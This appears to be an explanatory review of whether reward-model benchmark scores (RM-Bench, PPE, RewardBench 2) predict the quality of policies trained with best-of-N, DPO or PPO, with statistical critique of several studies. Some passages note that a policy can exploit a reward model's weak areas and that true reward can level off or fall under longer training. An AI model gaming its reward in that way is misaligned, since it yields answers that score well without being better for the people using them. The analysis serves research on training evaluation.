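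The RM-Bench paper compared reward models' scores on the benchmark with the results of policies trained using those models. The policies were tested on mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety, with two tests in each area. The paper used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety, and Normal accuracy for code on the grounds that code answers tend to share a style. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07). The same analysis with RewardBench scores gave 0.21 (p = 0.51).

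The paper doesn't state the number of data points, but four reward models in three domains would give twelve, and both p-values fit that number. With twelve independent points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.85 for the first correlation and from −0.41 to 0.70 for the second. Each interval contains the other correlation's estimate. If the two correlations came from separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The two correlations use the same policies, however, so a proper test would also require knowing how closely the two benchmarks' scores agree.

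The evidence is weaker than even twelve data points would suggest, because they come from only four reward models, with three points each. The four models also cover a narrow range, with RM-Bench averages between 52% and 60%. The abstract's claim that RM-Bench "strongly correlates with policy model performance" therefore goes well beyond the data. The result is consistent with RM-Bench being the better predictor, but it doesn't establish this.

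Liu and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produce policies that depend less on style. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, which can report results with and without an adjustment for length and formatting. The adjustment lowered scores less for policies trained with the more accurate reward models. A similar comparison on AlpacaEval, which adjusts only for length, showed the same pattern.

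This is plausible, since training against a reward model that favors a style rewards the policy for adopting it. But each comparison again has only four reward models. If their scores were unrelated to the policies' results, all four would still fall in the expected order by chance one time in 24. The AlpacaEval result adds little independent evidence because it comes from the same policies. Liu and colleagues also caution that the correlations may not hold with other base models, algorithms or training settings.

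### Votes on nine trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and compared it with people's votes on trained policies. One part of the benchmark contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The other contains questions with checkable answers in five areas, including mathematics, code and general knowledge. Each question comes with 32 answers from one language model.

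For the experiment, they chose nine leading reward models and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each:

- They collected 8,000 prompts and had the Llama model write 16 answers to each.
- Each reward model scored all 16. Its highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a random position in its ranking became the rejected one. The random position was the same for every reward model.
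- They trained the Llama model on the resulting pairs with DPO.
- They put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. Users saw the names of the models only after voting.

The table shows each policy's rating, with a margin of error of about ten points, and the reward model's average pairwise accuracy on the checkable questions.

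| Reward model used for training | Arena rating of the policy | Accuracy on checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 60% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 63% |
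| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. They include the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which had the best RM-Bench average in October 2024, and Nemotron, by far the largest. The differences are modest, though. The best policy leads the worst by 44 points, so it should win about 56% of the comparisons between them.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried. Accuracy on the checkable questions also helped predict them, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. The correlation between the two columns above is 0.60, but with nine reward models its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.90.

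Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the results of DPO. A reward model can rank models correctly by learning which ones tend to write better answers, but for DPO it must rank different answers from the same model.

A reward model's scores in its weaker categories also predicted the ratings better than its average score did. Using scores from the low end of each model's range across categories, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding of this kind as a reason to design leaderboards that identify shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

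These high correlations need some caution because Frick and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category. They report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall, but with only nine reward models, about one combination in 70 would reach that level in either direction by chance alone. Many of the correlations were in the same direction, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation, but a new set of reward models would be a fairer test of the best measures.

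PPE also closely resembled the setting in which the reward models were used. Its human votes, seven eighths of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena, so the same user habits could affect both the benchmark scores and the final ratings. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the measures based on human votes became slightly less predictive, while those based on checkable answers remained equally predictive.

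RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings. Frick and colleagues had picked popular, high-scoring models from its leaderboard, so the models' scores differed only slightly. The result suggests that RewardBench couldn't identify the most useful of the leading models, but it doesn't show that a higher score makes a reward model worse.

RM-Bench doesn't predict the Arena ratings of the same policies any better. Five of the nine reward models appear in its published top 20, and the correlation between their RM-Bench averages and the policies' Arena ratings is −0.61. With only five models, whose averages lie within three points of each other, this correlation is far from significant, but it gives no evidence that RM-Bench helps in choosing among them.

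### Best-of-16 and RLHF on the same reward models

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in both main uses of reward models. For best-of-N, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, instruction following, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.91.

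Factuality was the most predictive subset. The Math subset was especially predictive of results in mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were less predictive, and Malik and colleagues attribute this to the seven tests not requiring those skills.

The experiment used favourable conditions, however. Malik and colleagues deliberately generated the answers with a weaker language model so that they would vary in quality. When they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were right, which left the reward models little to choose between, and results on the different tests no longer correlated with one another. If a developer's policy already answers most questions correctly, a benchmark score probably predicts the benefit of best-of-N less well.

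The RLHF experiments used PPO with 17 of the reward models, always starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table shows eight of the runs. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model's base and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
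| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu data | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Weak model | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Weakest model | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Very weak reward models gave poor results, and the weakest seriously damaged the policy. But among the nine reward models that shared the policy's origins and training prompts and scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark, a higher score did not visibly improve the policy. These reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.5, while the policies all ended between 59.5 and 60.7. The best result came from a reward model that scored 55.5.

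The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Reward models built on a Tulu base and trained on the same data led to policies that scored about four to six points higher, so training data can't explain the weak PPO results. Reward models built on a Tulu base but trained only on Skywork data also did worse, with results of 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same line of models as the policy, and that its training prompts should resemble those used in RLHF.

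Among the 14 reward models scoring at least 49.8, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.65 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results. The negative correlation comes mainly from the mismatched models, so it doesn't mean that higher accuracy makes PPO results worse. The corresponding PPO correlations for other benchmarks are also negative, at −0.72 for RM-Bench's average and −0.29 for PPE's human votes.

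Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote the best-of-16 answers and was also the starting policy for PPO, so the Llama-based reward models could rank the policy's early answers well, at least on the test prompts. The mismatch must therefore have another cause, such as how the models score answers to the PPO prompts or the new answers that the policy writes during training. Malik and colleagues got the same result with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but they didn't establish the cause.

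It is also unclear whether the rule about origins holds generally. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model and differ only in later training. Malik and colleagues tested one starting policy and only one mismatched base, partly because PPO is hard to set up when the policy and reward model split text into tokens differently. In the PPE experiment, InternLM2-7B, a reward model from a different family, produced one of the best Llama policies, while a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B produced no gain. That experiment used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so the rule may apply only when the policy generates new answers during training.

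### Accurate scores that vary too little

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the differences between them. Algorithms such as PPO make answers more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below. If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

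Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this with a quantity they call reward variance. For one prompt x and a policy π, it is the average squared distance of a score from the policy's mean score:

Reward variance = average over answers y from π of [r(x, y) − mean score]²

The time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3), where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the reward model's own score.

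Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with a very inaccurate one, because a model can rank every answer correctly while leaving arbitrarily small gaps between their scores. The variance of the rewards also depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. The proofs of these two results assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, and exact gradients rather than sample estimates.

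To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy rather than other language models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table gives accuracy on the policy's own answers and on answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

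| Share of training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. In the first few passes, some of the trained reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM's own scores did, but with longer training the true reward under these models levelled off sooner and could fall.

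The correlations cover only six reward models, and the artificial one has a large effect on them. Accuracy on the policy's answers and reward variance rank the other five identically, so the data can't show which matters more in ordinary reward models. The experiment proves that accuracy is not sufficient but doesn't show how often real reward models combine high accuracy with very small gaps.

The last column may matter more to someone choosing a reward model from a leaderboard, because benchmarks also use answers from language models other than the policy. On such answers, the reward model trained without any of the policy's own answers was the most accurate of the five. But it was the least accurate on the policy's answers, and the published rank correlations imply that it raised the true reward more slowly than any of the others, including the artificial one.

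In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that most increased the true reward depended on the policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but these didn't carry over to the true reward, so high variance doesn't guarantee a large true gain either.

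The theory helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-N results better than RLHF results. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The DPO training in the PPE experiment also used scores only to rank answers, which may be why pairwise accuracy predicted its results fairly well.

### Which uses of a score have support

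*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), by Wen, Lou and colleagues, examined whether accuracy on these benchmarks correlates with later performance. Studies since then suggest that it does to a limited extent, which depends on what a developer wants to decide.

Benchmark accuracy is best supported as a way to reject bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' runs, every reward model that scored below 45 on RewardBench 2 led to a worse policy than those that scored at least 49.8 and had matching origins and training prompts. This threshold comes from 17 runs with one starting policy, so it shouldn't serve as a general pass mark.

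A benchmark score is also a reasonable guide for choosing a reward model for best-of-N, especially if the score comes from the subject the model will be used on. The evidence is limited to sampling 16 answers per prompt from a fairly weak policy. Anyone who plans to sample many more should test the reward model at that number, because rare overrated answers are more likely to be selected as N grows.

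For RLHF, the evidence doesn't support choosing between two good reward models by their benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training method of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, instead of using the finished model. A developer can also collect answers from the policy, label some pairs, and check the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on them, though a short training run is the most direct test. Results by category deserve close attention because of the PPE finding about weak areas.

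Similarly high accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard and Easy pairs is good evidence that length and formatting don't dominate a reward model's ranking, but much weaker evidence about the policy trained with that model. A 2026 proof by Lamparth and colleagues concerns the limits of any score on fixed answers. They recommend testing a bias correction with at least two policies, using either best-of-N or RLHF.
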